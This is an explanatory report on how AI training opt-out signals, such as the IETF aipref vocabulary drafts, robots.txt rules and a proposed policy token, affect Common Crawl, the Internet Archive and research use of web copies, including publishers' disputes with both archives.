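# How AI opt-out signals affect Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and open research datasets

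## What the IETF's AI preference drafts let a website say about research and archiving

AI opt-out signals are machine-readable notices in which website operators ask others not to use their pages for artificial intelligence, usually for training models. Most build on robots.txt, a text file listing which crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically and in bulk) may fetch which pages. Search engines, AI companies and non-profits all run crawlers. The Common Crawl Foundation, a non-profit, runs CCBot and gives away copies of billions of pages. The Internet Archive keeps dated captures of pages in its public Wayback Machine. Academic researchers and builders of open models (AI models whose weights anyone may download) often work from such copies because they cannot afford to crawl the web themselves.

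A robots.txt file groups its rules by crawler. Each group starts with a User-Agent line, which names one crawler or uses an asterisk for all those not named elsewhere, followed by Allow and Disallow lines for particular paths. If two rules match a page, the one with the longer path applies. Compliance is voluntary. The rules don't cover what happens to a page once a crawler has it, as Google's Gary Illyes repeated in October 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google's Illyes*). Publishers who object to AI training have therefore had to work out which crawlers feed it and block them one by one. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, notes that the list needs a new entry whenever a new crawler appears. CCBot and the Wayback Machine's crawler end up on such lists because AI developers can train on the copies they make, but blocking them also denies those copies to everyone who wanted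 them for something else.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's voluntary technical standards, set up its AI Preferences working group, aipref, around the start of 2025 to give websites a more precise way to state their preferences. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) traces the effort partly to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to follow machine-readable preferences that still had to be defined. The group's charter, reproduced in the minutes of a July 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), refers to "building blocks" for expressing preferences about how content is collected and processed for AI development, deployment and use.

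The group has adopted two documents, a vocabulary of uses and a draft on how to attach a statement in that vocabulary to a page. The second, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), lets a site put the statement in a Content-Usage header that the server sends with the page, or in a Content-Usage line in robots.txt, such as this one.

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
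```

The Allow line covers whether crawlers may fetch content, and the Content-Usage line covers how that content may be used afterward. At a meeting in April 2026, the working group confirmed that it would keep the two strictly separate.

### The three categories of draft 08

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, by Paul Keller of Open Future and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, defines three usage categories, each with a short label that takes the value y (allow) or n (disallow). The current version is draft 08, from September 2026.

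AI Training, labelled train-ai, means "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". An asset is any digital file or stream, including a web page. A generative model is one that somebody uses, or makes available, to produce synthetic content. This definition excludes models for classification, ranking or scoring, even when they also output an explanation of their results. Training a model exclusively for non-generative tasks falls outside train-ai, even if the model could generate text.

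AI Use, labelled ai-use, covers feeding an asset to a generative model as input when the user did not supply it directly. The typical case is a chatbot that retrieves web pages to answer a question. The group has not yet decided whether pasting in a link counts as supplying the page directly.

The Search category (`search`) covers applications whose main purpose is to select assets and send people to them. Results must link to where the application retrieved the asset, any excerpts must help users judge relevance, and generated summaries do not qualify. A site that allows Search also allows the processing behind it, including training AI models, if those models and their outputs serve only the search application. Search overrides the other two categories, so a search engine may train a ranking or query-matching model on a page marked `train-ai=n, search=y`, even if that model counts as generative.

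After reading a statement, the recipient assigns each category one of three values: allowed, disallowed or unknown. If no preference is stated for a category, its value is unknown, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what the recipient should do then. Mistakes usually have the same result, as when a value is put in quotation marks and so doesn't count. If a page carries conflicting statements, such as one in robots.txt and another in the header, the most restrictive applies within each category, unless the parties have another way to settle the conflict. This rule does not undo the Search override, which determines the category a use belongs to, because the rule only compares statements about the same category. A contract that permits a use would normally prevail over the signal.

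### A worked example

Suppose a news site publishes "train-ai=n, search=y" for all its pages and blocks nobody. AI Training is disallowed, Search is allowed, and AI Use is unknown because the site left it out. Keller and Thomson do not discuss cases like those below, so the analysis is an interpretation of their definitions.

CCBot may fetch the pages. Storing them and offering them for download doesn't change a model's parameters, give a generative model input or send readers to the original, so it falls in none of the three categories and the site has expressed no preference about it. The refusal of training still applies to anyone who later trains a generative model on the Common Crawl copy, but that person may never learn of it. Recipients can act on a preference only if it arrives with the asset in a form they can read, and a page taken from a bulk dataset may have been separated from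 its robots.txt file.

A Wayback Machine capture is in much the same position. However, the Search category requires a link to where the application retrieved the page, and a link to an archived copy may not satisfy that requirement. This could matter if the archive used generative models to build its search, but it hardly matters for a plain keyword index, which needs no permission under AI Training or AI Use.

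The refusal also doesn't apply to a university that trains a hate-speech classifier on the pages, because the definition of a generative model expressly excludes classification. This holds even if the team fine-tunes a language model, provided that people use the result only to classify. It is less certain once the team publishes the weights, because somebody else could use the model to generate text again, and the definition also covers models that are "made available" for generating content. The text doesn't make clear how much the publisher's stated purpose would count.

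A site's refusal of AI training applies to a team training an open language model just as it does to a large company, because the definition has no exception for non-profit work, academic work or models given away free. The team may still go ahead, since the vocabulary does not settle whether anyone must follow a preference, but it would be acting against the site's stated wish.

The last case is a historian who has a language model summarise archived pages. The pages are input to a generative model, so the relevant category is AI Use. The site has not mentioned that category, so its preference is unknown. If the historian downloads the pages and uploads them to the model, the use probably falls outside the category, because the user has supplied them directly. If a program fetches them from the archive by their addresses, whether the category applies depends on the open question about links.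 The site has not objected in either case. To object, it would have to add ai-use=n, which would express an objection to both the historian's program and commercial answer engines.

Compare all this with the older instrument.

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

If CCBot complies, Common Crawl makes no new copy, so the classifier team, the open-model team and anyone studying the web through that dataset all lose the page. The Wayback Machine's crawler and every AI company's own crawler may still fetch it, and the companies may train on it without going against anything the site has written, because the block doesn't address training. *Content Usage Preferences* (2025), an earlier IETF attachment draft, explicitly states that preferences apply only to pages a crawler may fetch and that a Disallow line implies no preference. The block is therefore wider than the preference in that it ends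 every use of the Common Crawl copy, but much narrower in that it affects only one supplier.

### How research and preservation left the text

A mid-2025 editors' draft from the IETF listed "Text and Data Mining" as its first category. The term comes from EU copyright law and means automated analysis of large bodies of text or data. By September the category was named Automated Processing and had the label "bots". *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, draft 03 (Keller and Thomson, 2025), defined it as automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The category included AI Training, Generative AI Training and Search, and a preference on a broader category applied to any narrower one within it that the site did not address. On a plain reading, a site that wrote bots=n would have stated a preference against a linguist counting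 words in its text as well as against a developer training a chatbot on it.

The same drafts offset this breadth with a list of reasons for disregarding a preference. An August 2025 editors' draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) named free expression, safety, education, scholarship, research, preservation, interoperability and accessibility among the priorities that could override one. In its examples, a cultural heritage organisation could ignore a refusal of Automated Processing to give better access to historical web collections, and an educational institution could ignore a refusal of AI Training so that scholars could develop or use research tools. In September, Keller and Thomson reworked the passage to separate three grounds: agreements between the parties, explicit provisions of law, and discretion. Draft 03 narrowed discretion to situations where "widely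 recognized priorities" justify it.

Automated Processing, the broad category, was the first to be removed. Before a meeting in Zürich in October 2025, participants had filed objections to every category in draft 03, and one objection challenged both the nesting and the existence of any top-level category. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* records that the discussion of a catch-all ended without a clear preference either way. Participants from companies that build AI and also run search engines argued for defining categories by what users see in the output, and a small design team sketched a version on those lines. Draft 05, which Keller and Thomson issued on 1 December 2025, dropped Automated Processing and left only Search and a category for producing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. The most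 likely reason is that the catch-all had too little support. That would fit the result of a later last call, the round of comments in which a working group checks that it agrees on a text. The last call failed to find consensus, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated and non-authoritative summary of a March 2026 session. In the IETF minutes from that month, co-chair Mark Nottingham reported that the group had removed many of the contentious terms.

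Draft 05 kept the list of overriding priorities, including its heritage and education examples. The list was dropped after three days of argument in April 2026, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), which often identify speakers only by first name. A participant named Alyssa proposed replacing the list with a short historical summary of practice in safety, accessibility and the public interest. Lila wanted to keep it because libraries and universities avoid risk and need to see that the usual public-interest exceptions are still open to them. (This may be L. Bailey of the Internet Archive, who co-wrote *AI Preferences Signaling* (Badii, Bailey and Levy, 2025), a draft on how preference signals affect people other than publishers.) A participant listed as Timid Robot went further and asked for formal exclusions, so that nobody would have to defend research or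 accessibility separately inside each category. Glenn strongly opposed this, arguing that exceptions that work like licence terms, and policy on access to the internet, were beyond the group's charter.

On the last day, criticism extended to the historical summary, which Christopher Flammang and Henk Birkholz found confusing, incomplete and too close to American ideas such as fair use. Others repeated that research bodies and web archives needed some guidance. Participants settled on keeping the document neutral, so that it would neither appear to grant a licence nor imply that it was removing exceptions the law already gives.

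In draft 06, published on 28 April, Keller and Thomson kept one sentence saying that other considerations might take precedence over a preference, especially where the public interest is concerned. They removed that sentence too in draft 07, dated 19 August. That draft states that the specification does not consider "situations or purposes" that might justify following or not following a preference, and that the matter is out of scope. Draft 08 repeats this. The arguments about neutrality and the charter probably explain the final cut, since nobody is on record in April as saying that archives or researchers should obey every preference.

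When the old list was removed, archives and researchers lost a passage that a cautious university lawyer could cite when the institution was relying on its own judgment. Lila argued that such institutions do hold back without one. They lost no permission, because the list was only an illustration in a document that already left compliance to the recipient. Every version from August 2025 to draft 08 has also kept a sentence in its introduction stating that preferences are without prejudice to exceptions and limitations in copyright law, so a library that relies on a statutory exception still has it.

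The narrower categories made up for some of this. The heritage example described an archive ignoring a refusal of Automated Processing, and sites can no longer express that refusal in the aipref vocabulary, so archives lost fairly little. The same is true of researchers who train classifiers, though earlier proposals could have covered their models. A poll at the April meeting favoured a broad definition covering AI models in general, because of a worry that someone could train a model for a harmless purpose and later use it to generate content. Draft 06 then covered any model that "can" generate content, which on its face would include a classifier built on a language model. Draft 07 changed the test to how people use the model, and draft 08 added the express exclusion. Academic teams that train generative models lost their example, and none of these changes made up for it.

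### The policy token draft

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a separate and simpler proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it. Under the proposal, a site writes an ordinary robots.txt group but replaces the crawler's name with a "policy token" that names a use, so robots.txt needs no new kind of line. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces the draft's example.

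```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses AI training for the whole site except the press kit. The draft uses a group because Google's robots.txt parser discards lines it does not recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*), so it would ignore a Content-Usage line until Google changed the software. Parsers can already read groups, and one that does not recognise the token skips it as it would the name of any unfamiliar crawler. The draft uses the aipref vocabulary's definition of training, so it too excludes classification and ranking.

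In such a group, "Disallow" unusually applies to how a page is used rather than whether it is fetched. Sasson notes that a training crawler which respects the token still requests the page. One can infer from this mechanism that the token doesn't call for any change in what CCBot or the Wayback Machine's crawler collects, since neither trains models itself, and that it applies instead to whoever later trains a generative model on the copies. The practical difficulty from the worked example remains, because the later user still has to find out about the token somehow.

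Existing blocks do not carry over to the token. A wildcard group ("User-Agent: *") never matches it, and a site whose file has no group for the token is treated as having no preference about training. Under Kelley's scheme, this includes sites that now block every crawler, even though those blocks keep out the archives. Such a site could in principle add the token and readmit the archives, but it may hesitate because only four companies have promised to honour the token, and anyone else can use Common Crawl's copies. The four companies do not honour it yet either. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, Google aims for early 2027, OpenAI says it will start in the coming months, and Anthropic has begun the work but gives no date.

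Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, stresses that the proposal has little official weight. It is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and the IETF receives more than a thousand of these a year. The working group had not considered it when the companies made their announcements. But Cooper also thinks that adoption by firms of this size could make it the de facto standard, whatever the IETF decides. Cooper's main complaint is that the token has no counterpart for search or for AI Use. Two of its backers hold nearly the whole web search market and could have made "search: yes; AI training: no" easy to declare. Without a token for AI Use, a site that cares about chatbots answering from its pages needs another way to state its preference.

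None of the drafts had become a standard by the end of November, after the IETF's meeting that month. The current version of the vocabulary was still draft 08, which opens with a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus "either in whole or part". The attachment draft had reached version 05 in August. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page shows that the group moved its target date for submitting both documents for publication from August 2025 to August 2026, which has also passed. Of the three categories, Cooper describes the definition of training as close to settled, that of search as mostly agreed for now, and that of AI Use as still in contention. Kelley's draft was still an individual submission without formal status on 28 November, when *One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) surveyed the companies' plans.

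## Common Crawl and the publishers who want to leave its dataset

Common Crawl has been copying the web since 2007 and now releases a new dataset about once a month. The October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed data, according to its blog. According to a Mozilla Foundation report (2024), the founders wanted to imitate Google's web crawling so that researchers and smaller businesses could work with data that usually only big technology companies had.

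Each release samples a list that Common Crawl (2025) puts at more than a trillion pages, and CCBot favours domains that are well connected to the rest of the web. The June 2026 crawl took 17 days and covered 33.6 million registered domains (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). When a site opts out, CCBot can fetch other pages instead, so the size of a release is almost no guide to how many sites have opted out. Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that the published statistics don't model what each crawl samples.

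Much of the research that uses these copies is unrelated to training AI. Economists have used company websites in the archive to track which European firms adopt new technology, and Common Crawl's staff have used it to check whether text on popular sites has enough colour contrast for people with poor sight. Mark Nottingham, the aipref co-chair, ran a checking tool over more than 120 million archived server responses to see how sites use HTTP headers (*Informing HTTP Extension Design with Data*). Thom Vaughan, the foundation's principal engineer, argues in Common Crawl's *Notes from HTTP Workshop Basel and IETF 126 Vienna* (2026) that lists of top sites miss the parish councils, small businesses and personal blogs that still make up much of the web. Research on AI blocking also depends on the archive. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) traced the spread of such blocks through robots.txt files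 from 15 Common Crawl snapshots.

AI developers are the other large group of users. They mostly use filtered versions, such as C4 and FineWeb, instead of the raw crawl. The best-known figures on their reliance are old. Mozilla found that 64% of the language models it examined from 2019 to 2023 had trained on Common Crawl data in some form, and filtered Common Crawl text made up about 60% of the training mix of OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. Both numbers appear in Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*, by the search consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan, who adds that the leading labs stopped disclosing their mixes around 2023, so nobody outside those companies can say what the share is today.

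### Whether a usage signal survives the copying

A usage signal leaves the page in the archive, unlike a block on CCBot. It works only if it is included with the copy and obeyed by whoever downloads it, and Common Crawl can't control what downloaders do.

The first condition is already partly met. Common Crawl keeps both HTTP headers and robots.txt files, the two places where a site can state an aipref preference. Its main files, in the WARC format, store each page with the headers the server sent. Xue (2024), in *A Further Look Into the Prevalence of Various ML Opt–Out Protocols*, searched 31.5 million of these records from December 2023 for an older header that reserves text and data mining rights, and found it on 412. Common Crawl stores robots.txt files in a separate set. For June 2026, that set takes up 0.15 tebibytes compressed, compared with 82.68 for the pages. It includes files from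 sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, such as the BBC, whose block appears in the stored copies month after month.

Archived copies of robots.txt also keep lines that are not part of the standard. Marcin Lawenda of the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center used them to date a change at Shoptet, an e-commerce platform with many Czech and Slovak customers. On 23 of 25 sampled shops, the line "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" had appeared between the August and September 2026 captures (Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*). The line's format comes from the network company Cloudflare and serves much the same purpose as aipref's Content-Usage line. There is no obvious reason why archived copies would not also keep a Content-Usage line or a group for the policy token.

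Getting the signal from the archive to the person training a model is harder. Common Crawl also publishes text-only files, and someone who downloads only those would probably never see the header. To find a preference in robots.txt, they would have to fetch the separate set of robots.txt files, look up the site and match the rule to the page's path. Anyone who then publishes a filtered dataset would have to pass the result on. Common Crawl could remove some of these steps by publishing the preferences it finds as labels for each page. It has done something similar with labels from IBM that let users filter the crawl by quality and subject.

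Stored robots.txt files also go out of date. Each one shows a site's preferences on the day CCBot visited, so a refusal added in 2026 doesn't appear beside a page captured in 2019. In November 2026, a participant on the working group's mailing list asked who is bound by a reading of robots.txt, and for how long (IETF).

Lawenda's data also show that sites can signal an AI opt-out and stay in Common Crawl, while sites that block CCBot mostly drop out. By default, Shoptet opts its shops out of AI training but lets CCBot fetch their pages, and these shops account for most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs on domain lists drawn from Common Crawl. Cloudflare offers customers a ready-made robots.txt that disallows CCBot, among other crawlers. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 46 of the 47 sites using that file were missing from the Common Crawl list. Owners in both groups may have wanted to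 keep their pages out of AI training, but blocking CCBot also kept the pages from people who use Common Crawl for other purposes.

### How often CCBot is refused

The share of sites that block CCBot in robots.txt depends heavily on which sites are counted. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 9.5% of the million most popular websites blocked it in August and September 2025, slightly fewer than blocked OpenAI's GPTBot. Mohanadasan cites 2026 figures from the HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how sites are built, showing that about 492,000 sites name CCBot and that about 95% of those mentions block it.

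Ordinary sites opt out much less often. Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, and the counts imply that about 2% of the 7,787 that responded named CCBot in an opt-out. The sample also exposed a flaw in earlier research that took its list of domains from Common Crawl. Sites that block its crawler rarely enter the archive, so such a list tends to leave out sites that opt out. In Slovakia it missed about a third of all AI opt-outs. The size of the gap in the other four countries in the study is unknown because their registries do not publish their domains.

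Sites that permit CCBot in robots.txt can still block it by other means. In *Web Crawl Refusals*, a study presented at the IETF's Madrid meeting in July 2025, Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025) looked for sites that did this. They used the snapshot CC-MAIN-2023-50, from November and December 2023, because Common Crawl also saves failed responses. They built 147 search patterns for explicit refusals from the text of those error pages, and labelled each pattern by type (an outright block, a challenge, a browser check or a demand for JavaScript), stated reason and the software responsible.

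About 800,000 sites, or 1.68% of those in the snapshot, had explicitly refused CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Roughly 80% of them refused every request. The sites used 31 different status codes, some of them wrongly. Code 429, for example, means "too many requests" and should be temporary, but 40% of the sites that sent it never let CCBot in. The code therefore doesn't show whether a crawler should try again later or stop. The 800,000 figure is a minimum because it leaves out servers that refused without an explicit response.

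ModSecurity, a firewall program that runs on web servers, accounted for 70% of the refusing domains, and 92% of those were with one hosting group, Newfold Digital. A single rule at that company blocked CCBot from over half a million sites. It is unlikely that each owner chose this, especially since none of them had disallowed CCBot in robots.txt.

Site owners can easily miss bot defences of this kind. The software runs in front of the site, often on a network company's machines, and checks each visitor's name, address or behaviour. It answers suspect visitors with an error page or a browser test. CCBot doesn't run JavaScript, so it can't pass a test that requires it. An owner who visits with an ordinary browser sees the site as usual, and robots.txt still appears to let the crawler in. Some suspicion is reasonable, since other crawlers pretend to be CCBot. The foundation publishes the addresses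 CCBot really uses so that defences can check them (Common Crawl's *CCBot*).

These defences have probably become more common since 2023, though the refusals study can't show it. Cloudflare classes CCBot as an AI bot, and in July 2025 it changed how it handles AI crawlers on new domains. Mohanadasan says it began blocking them by default, while Lawenda, citing Cloudflare, says it asks new customers whether to allow them. If Lawenda is right, site owners do make a choice, but they may not realise that it covers a public archive. Lawenda could not measure these blocks because they leave no trace in a site's files. Blocking also affects archives with no connection to AI. Common Crawl's *IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (2024) reports that some US government websites had accidentally blocked the End of Term Archive, the official project to preserve such sites when a presidential term ends.

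### The publishers' case

Large news publishers, by contrast, know what they are blocking. Their main complaint is that blocking CCBot does not affect the articles it has already copied.

The dispute became public on 4 November 2025, when The Atlantic published Alex Reisner's investigation, *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*. In passages quoted by Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*, Reisner wrote that Common Crawl had "opened a back door" for AI companies to train on paywalled journalism, and named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among those using the archive. He also wrote that the foundation appeared to be lying to publishers about removals and was hiding what the archive contained. Articles from The New York Times and from members of the Danish Rights Alliance were still available,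 although Common Crawl had agreed to remove the newspaper's content and had confirmed the Danish request.

The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for American publishers, took up the complaint on 29 April 2026. In its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), it acknowledged that the foundation respects robots.txt but called this insufficient, because old articles keep reaching AI developers. Some members had requested removal more than two and a half years earlier, without success. The Alliance noted that Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to delete any content at any time. It asked for prompt removal on request, a public statement that the foundation doesn't own the pages and can't license them, licensing contacts for publishers, and terms that forbid AI use of the archive.

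These demands are partly about money. Publishers sell licences to AI companies, and the letter argues that a free copy of the same articles undercuts those sales while chatbots compete for the publishers' readers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data are consistent with the claim about licence sales. The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde all let OpenAI's crawlers in under licensing agreements and block others, which makes little sense if the others can get the articles elsewhere. The alliance also questioned the foundation's independence, calculating from tax filings that more than 60% of the foundation's 2024 donations came from donors tied to leading AI companies or data brokers.

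The demand for new terms goes much further than the demand for removal. A ban on "AI purposes" would cover the whole archive, including pages whose owners don't object. The ban has none of the limits in aipref's definition of training, so on a plain reading it would also stop a university from using the data to build a spam filter.

In June, a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter that rejected the idea of opting out, stating that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime." Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that the group told Common Crawl to stop scraping, keeping or sharing its members' protected content. The group also alleged that the foundation had sometimes confirmed it was complying with removal instructions, but said much later that technical costs had prevented it from doing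 so. The group's lawyers are examining whether such statements amount to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation.

### Common Crawl's reply and its opt-out registry

Common Crawl answered The Atlantic on the day of publication. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), it denied lying and stated that CCBot does not log in to websites or go behind paywalls. The two sides may mean different things by a paywall. Some sites send the full article to every visitor and rely on JavaScript to cover it, so a crawler that doesn't run JavaScript receives the text without bypassing anything. Common Crawl can fairly say that the server sent it the text, although the publisher can also fairly regard that text as reserved for subscribers.

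In its reply, Common Crawl concedes the main point about removals. It says it can't edit WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. A search that returns "no captures" therefore doesn't prove that a page is gone. Researchers do need a dataset to stay the same so that others can check their results. But under this practice, a company that downloads whole files still gets an article that a historian can't find by searching, and the company's use is the one publishers most want to prevent. Deleting the files would stop new downloads, but it would do some damage to the research record and wouldn't affect copies that AI developers already hold.

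The foundation also said that gifts from AI companies cover a small fraction of its needs and give donors no say over what it collects. The small fraction is hard to reconcile with the alliance's figure of 60%, unless money from earlier years pays for much of the work. Neither figure is evidence that a donor has influenced a decision about removal.

Common Crawl responded to publishers' requests by opening an opt-out registry in September 2025, to publish every legal request it receives and alert downloaders who had not heard of them. By June 2026 the registry listed the BBC, The Guardian, the Financial Times and many others, with more than 900 news sites under the News/Media Alliance's entry. Because the registry lists domains, developers can use it to filter crawls from years before a publisher objected, which they cannot do with a stored robots.txt. The alliance objected that hardly anyone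 would know to do this. In its letter, it noted that the registry was one of 27 links at the foot of the home page, and that the text said the publishers had asked to be left out of crawls but did not tell users to avoid their articles.

Common Crawl has consistently supported preference signals. It took part in aipref before the group had a charter, and Vaughan submitted a proposed vocabulary in January 2025. Like the current drafts, his proposal treated signals as advisory, but it listed "non-commercial" among the possible restrictions on training (Vaughan (2025)). A site could apparently have used it to distinguish a university's model from a company's, which the current vocabulary doesn't allow. In June 2026 the executive director, Rich Skrenta, wrote that the foundation was still working on the standard and refining the registry (Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*). He had been blunter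 about publishers to The Atlantic, saying "you shouldn't have put your content on the internet" if you didn't want it there.

As of early December 2026, no publisher is known to have sued Common Crawl, and no settlement has been announced. Rights holders have instead sued companies that use such data. In February, authors filed a proposed class action accusing Adobe of training its SlimLM models on their books through RedPajama and Common Crawl (Atkins, 2026, *Adobe Faces Another Suit Over Alleged AI Training Piracy*). A case filed in November is closer to Common Crawl's situation because it targets a supplier of scraped content. The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, of being a "dealer" that sells scraped news to AI developers (Law360, *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*). Common Crawl gives its copies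 away, which could matter to a court, but a ruling that a middleman is liable for supplying such copies would still seriously threaten it.

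## The Internet Archive and the news sites that block it

The Internet Archive also keeps copies of news articles, but unlike Common Crawl it doesn't distribute them in bulk. Its Wayback Machine has captured web pages since 1996 and now holds more than a trillion. Its crawlers fetch over a billion addresses a day, some because a Wikipedia editor has just linked to them. A reader enters an address, picks a date and sees the page as it was then. The service's director, Mark Graham, explains in the Internet Archive's podcast transcript *Wayback Machine Director* (2026) that the underlying files are generally not public, and that people get single pages through the "thin straw" of the Wayback Machine.

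Programs can get at more, because the Wayback Machine can list large numbers of captured addresses for a site and the Archive has APIs, which let software request data directly. If a newspaper blocks OpenAI's crawler but allows the Archive's, somebody could list the newspaper's captured addresses and replay the articles one after another from the Archive's servers. The newspaper's robots.txt doesn't apply there because it covers only the newspaper's own site, and the requests don't appear in the newspaper's logs. Robert Hahn, The Guardian's head of business affairs and licensing, thought the API was an "obvious place" for AI companies to plug in their machines. He considered the Wayback Machine itself "less risky" because its data is not as well structured, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

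### How the blocks spread

In August 2025, Reddit announced that it would block the Archive from capturing anything but its homepage, including posts, comments and profiles. It said it had caught AI companies scraping its data from the Wayback Machine (the programmer Simon Willison quotes The Verge's report). That year USA Today Co., the largest US newspaper publisher, added two crawler names associated with the Archive to its papers' robots.txt files. The New York Times began what it calls "hard blocking" late in 2025 and added a robots.txt rule at the end of the year. The Guardian found in its logs that the Archive visited often, and agreed on narrower limits with it.

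Harvard's Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, made these decisions widely known on 28 January 2026. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes its count at length. The journalist Ben Welsh collects the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites, and 241 of those sites, in nine countries, disallowed at least one of four crawlers linked to the Archive. Most of the 241 came from the decision of one company, USA Today Co., which owned 87% of them but only 18% of the full list. By those figures, nearly all the company's sites had such a rule, compared with about 3% of the others. In May, Nieman Lab put the company's share at about 80%, which would raise the figure for the others to about 5%.

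The blocking had spread to other chains by May. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports a total of 382 sites in ten countries, of which 93% are American and 342 are local outlets. Many belong to USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group or Tribune Publishing, five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States. This count is not quite comparable with the earlier one, because Deck and Tameez also searched for the crawler name Heritrix and its variants and checked some sites that were not on Welsh's list. Part of the increase may come from this broader search.

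A robots.txt count also includes rules that have no effect. Graham told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine doesn't use the names "ia_archiver", "ia_archiverbot" or "ia_archiver-web.archive.org". Deck and Tameez kept the last one in their count because publishers list it believing that it belongs to the Archive. USA Today Co.'s papers also name archive.org_bot, so the problem hardly affects them. It matters more for another widely repeated figure, the company Originality AI's count of 23 major publications that block ia_archiverbot, which The Next Web cites in *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*.

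The May count appears to be the latest. In October 2026 the Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist were among more than 40 new members of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). Joining doesn't by itself change a publisher's policy on archiving.

### What each kind of restriction removes

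| Restriction | Example | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| A robots.txt rule | Papers owned by USA Today Co. | New captures, if the Archive's crawler obeys |
| A hard block on the server or network | The New York Times | New captures, whether or not the crawler obeys robots.txt |
| Limits on the API and on address searches | The Guardian | Article pages; homepages and topic pages stay visible |
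| Exclusion from the Wayback Machine | Des Moines Register | All captures, including old ones |

The first two restrictions stop the Archive from collecting pages but don't affect its earlier captures. Exclusion makes those earlier captures unavailable to users. Anyone who looks up the Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. paper, gets a message that the address "has been excluded from the Wayback Machine", even for articles from years before the dispute.

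The Guardian mainly restricts access to the Archive's copies of its articles. If the Archive keeps capturing the articles while hiding them, it could show them again later. A hard block prevents the Archive from capturing them, so the only copies left to show would be any the publisher kept.

However, missing captures do not prove that a site blocked the Archive. The number of homepage snapshots across 100 news publications fell by 87% between May and October 2025, and *The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet* (Deck and Tameez, 2025) linked the drop to a "breakdown" in archiving projects.

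### Whether AI companies took news from the Archive

By May 2026, no news publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had scraped its articles from the Wayback Machine. The Guardian had documented no case and described its limits on the Archive as a precaution. The Atlantic also blocks the Archive. Its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, gave as a reason that whatever goes into the Wayback Machine will reach the big AI companies and everyone building a smaller AI product.

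The Times has made a stronger claim. It first objected that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access" to its journalism, including to AI companies. A spokesperson, Graham James, later said that AI companies are using Times content on the Archive, in violation of copyright law, to compete with the paper. His statement, as The Next Web quotes it, names no company or dataset. Reddit says it caught scrapers taking its content from the Archive, but that content is forum posts rather than journalism. Reddit also sells access to those posts, so it had a commercial reason to stop scrapers from getting them through the Archive.

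The Next Web also cites an analysis by The Washington Post (2023) as having found Internet Archive data in major AI training datasets. The Post examined C4, which Google built from an April 2019 Common Crawl scrape and which developers used to train Google's T5 and Facebook's LLaMA. Any Archive pages in C4 were therefore there because CCBot had visited the Archive's website, so their presence doesn't show that an AI company took news from the Wayback Machine. C4 also included text from the newspapers' own sites, which AI developers didn't need the Wayback Machine to get. Among some 15 million sites in the dataset, nytimes.com ranked fourth and theguardian.com seventh.

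The analysis does support a weaker version of the publishers' worry, because another crawler can copy archived pages and pass them on. The analysis also predates the blocks by several years, and developers have more reason to look for copies elsewhere now that many newspapers block AI crawlers.

In May 2023, someone used 64 virtual machines hosted by Amazon to request text files from the Internet Archive in bulk. The machines sent tens of thousands of requests a second and took the site down for about an hour, according to The Desk (2023), which does not identify the user. The files were made from scanned documents, not captures of news pages.

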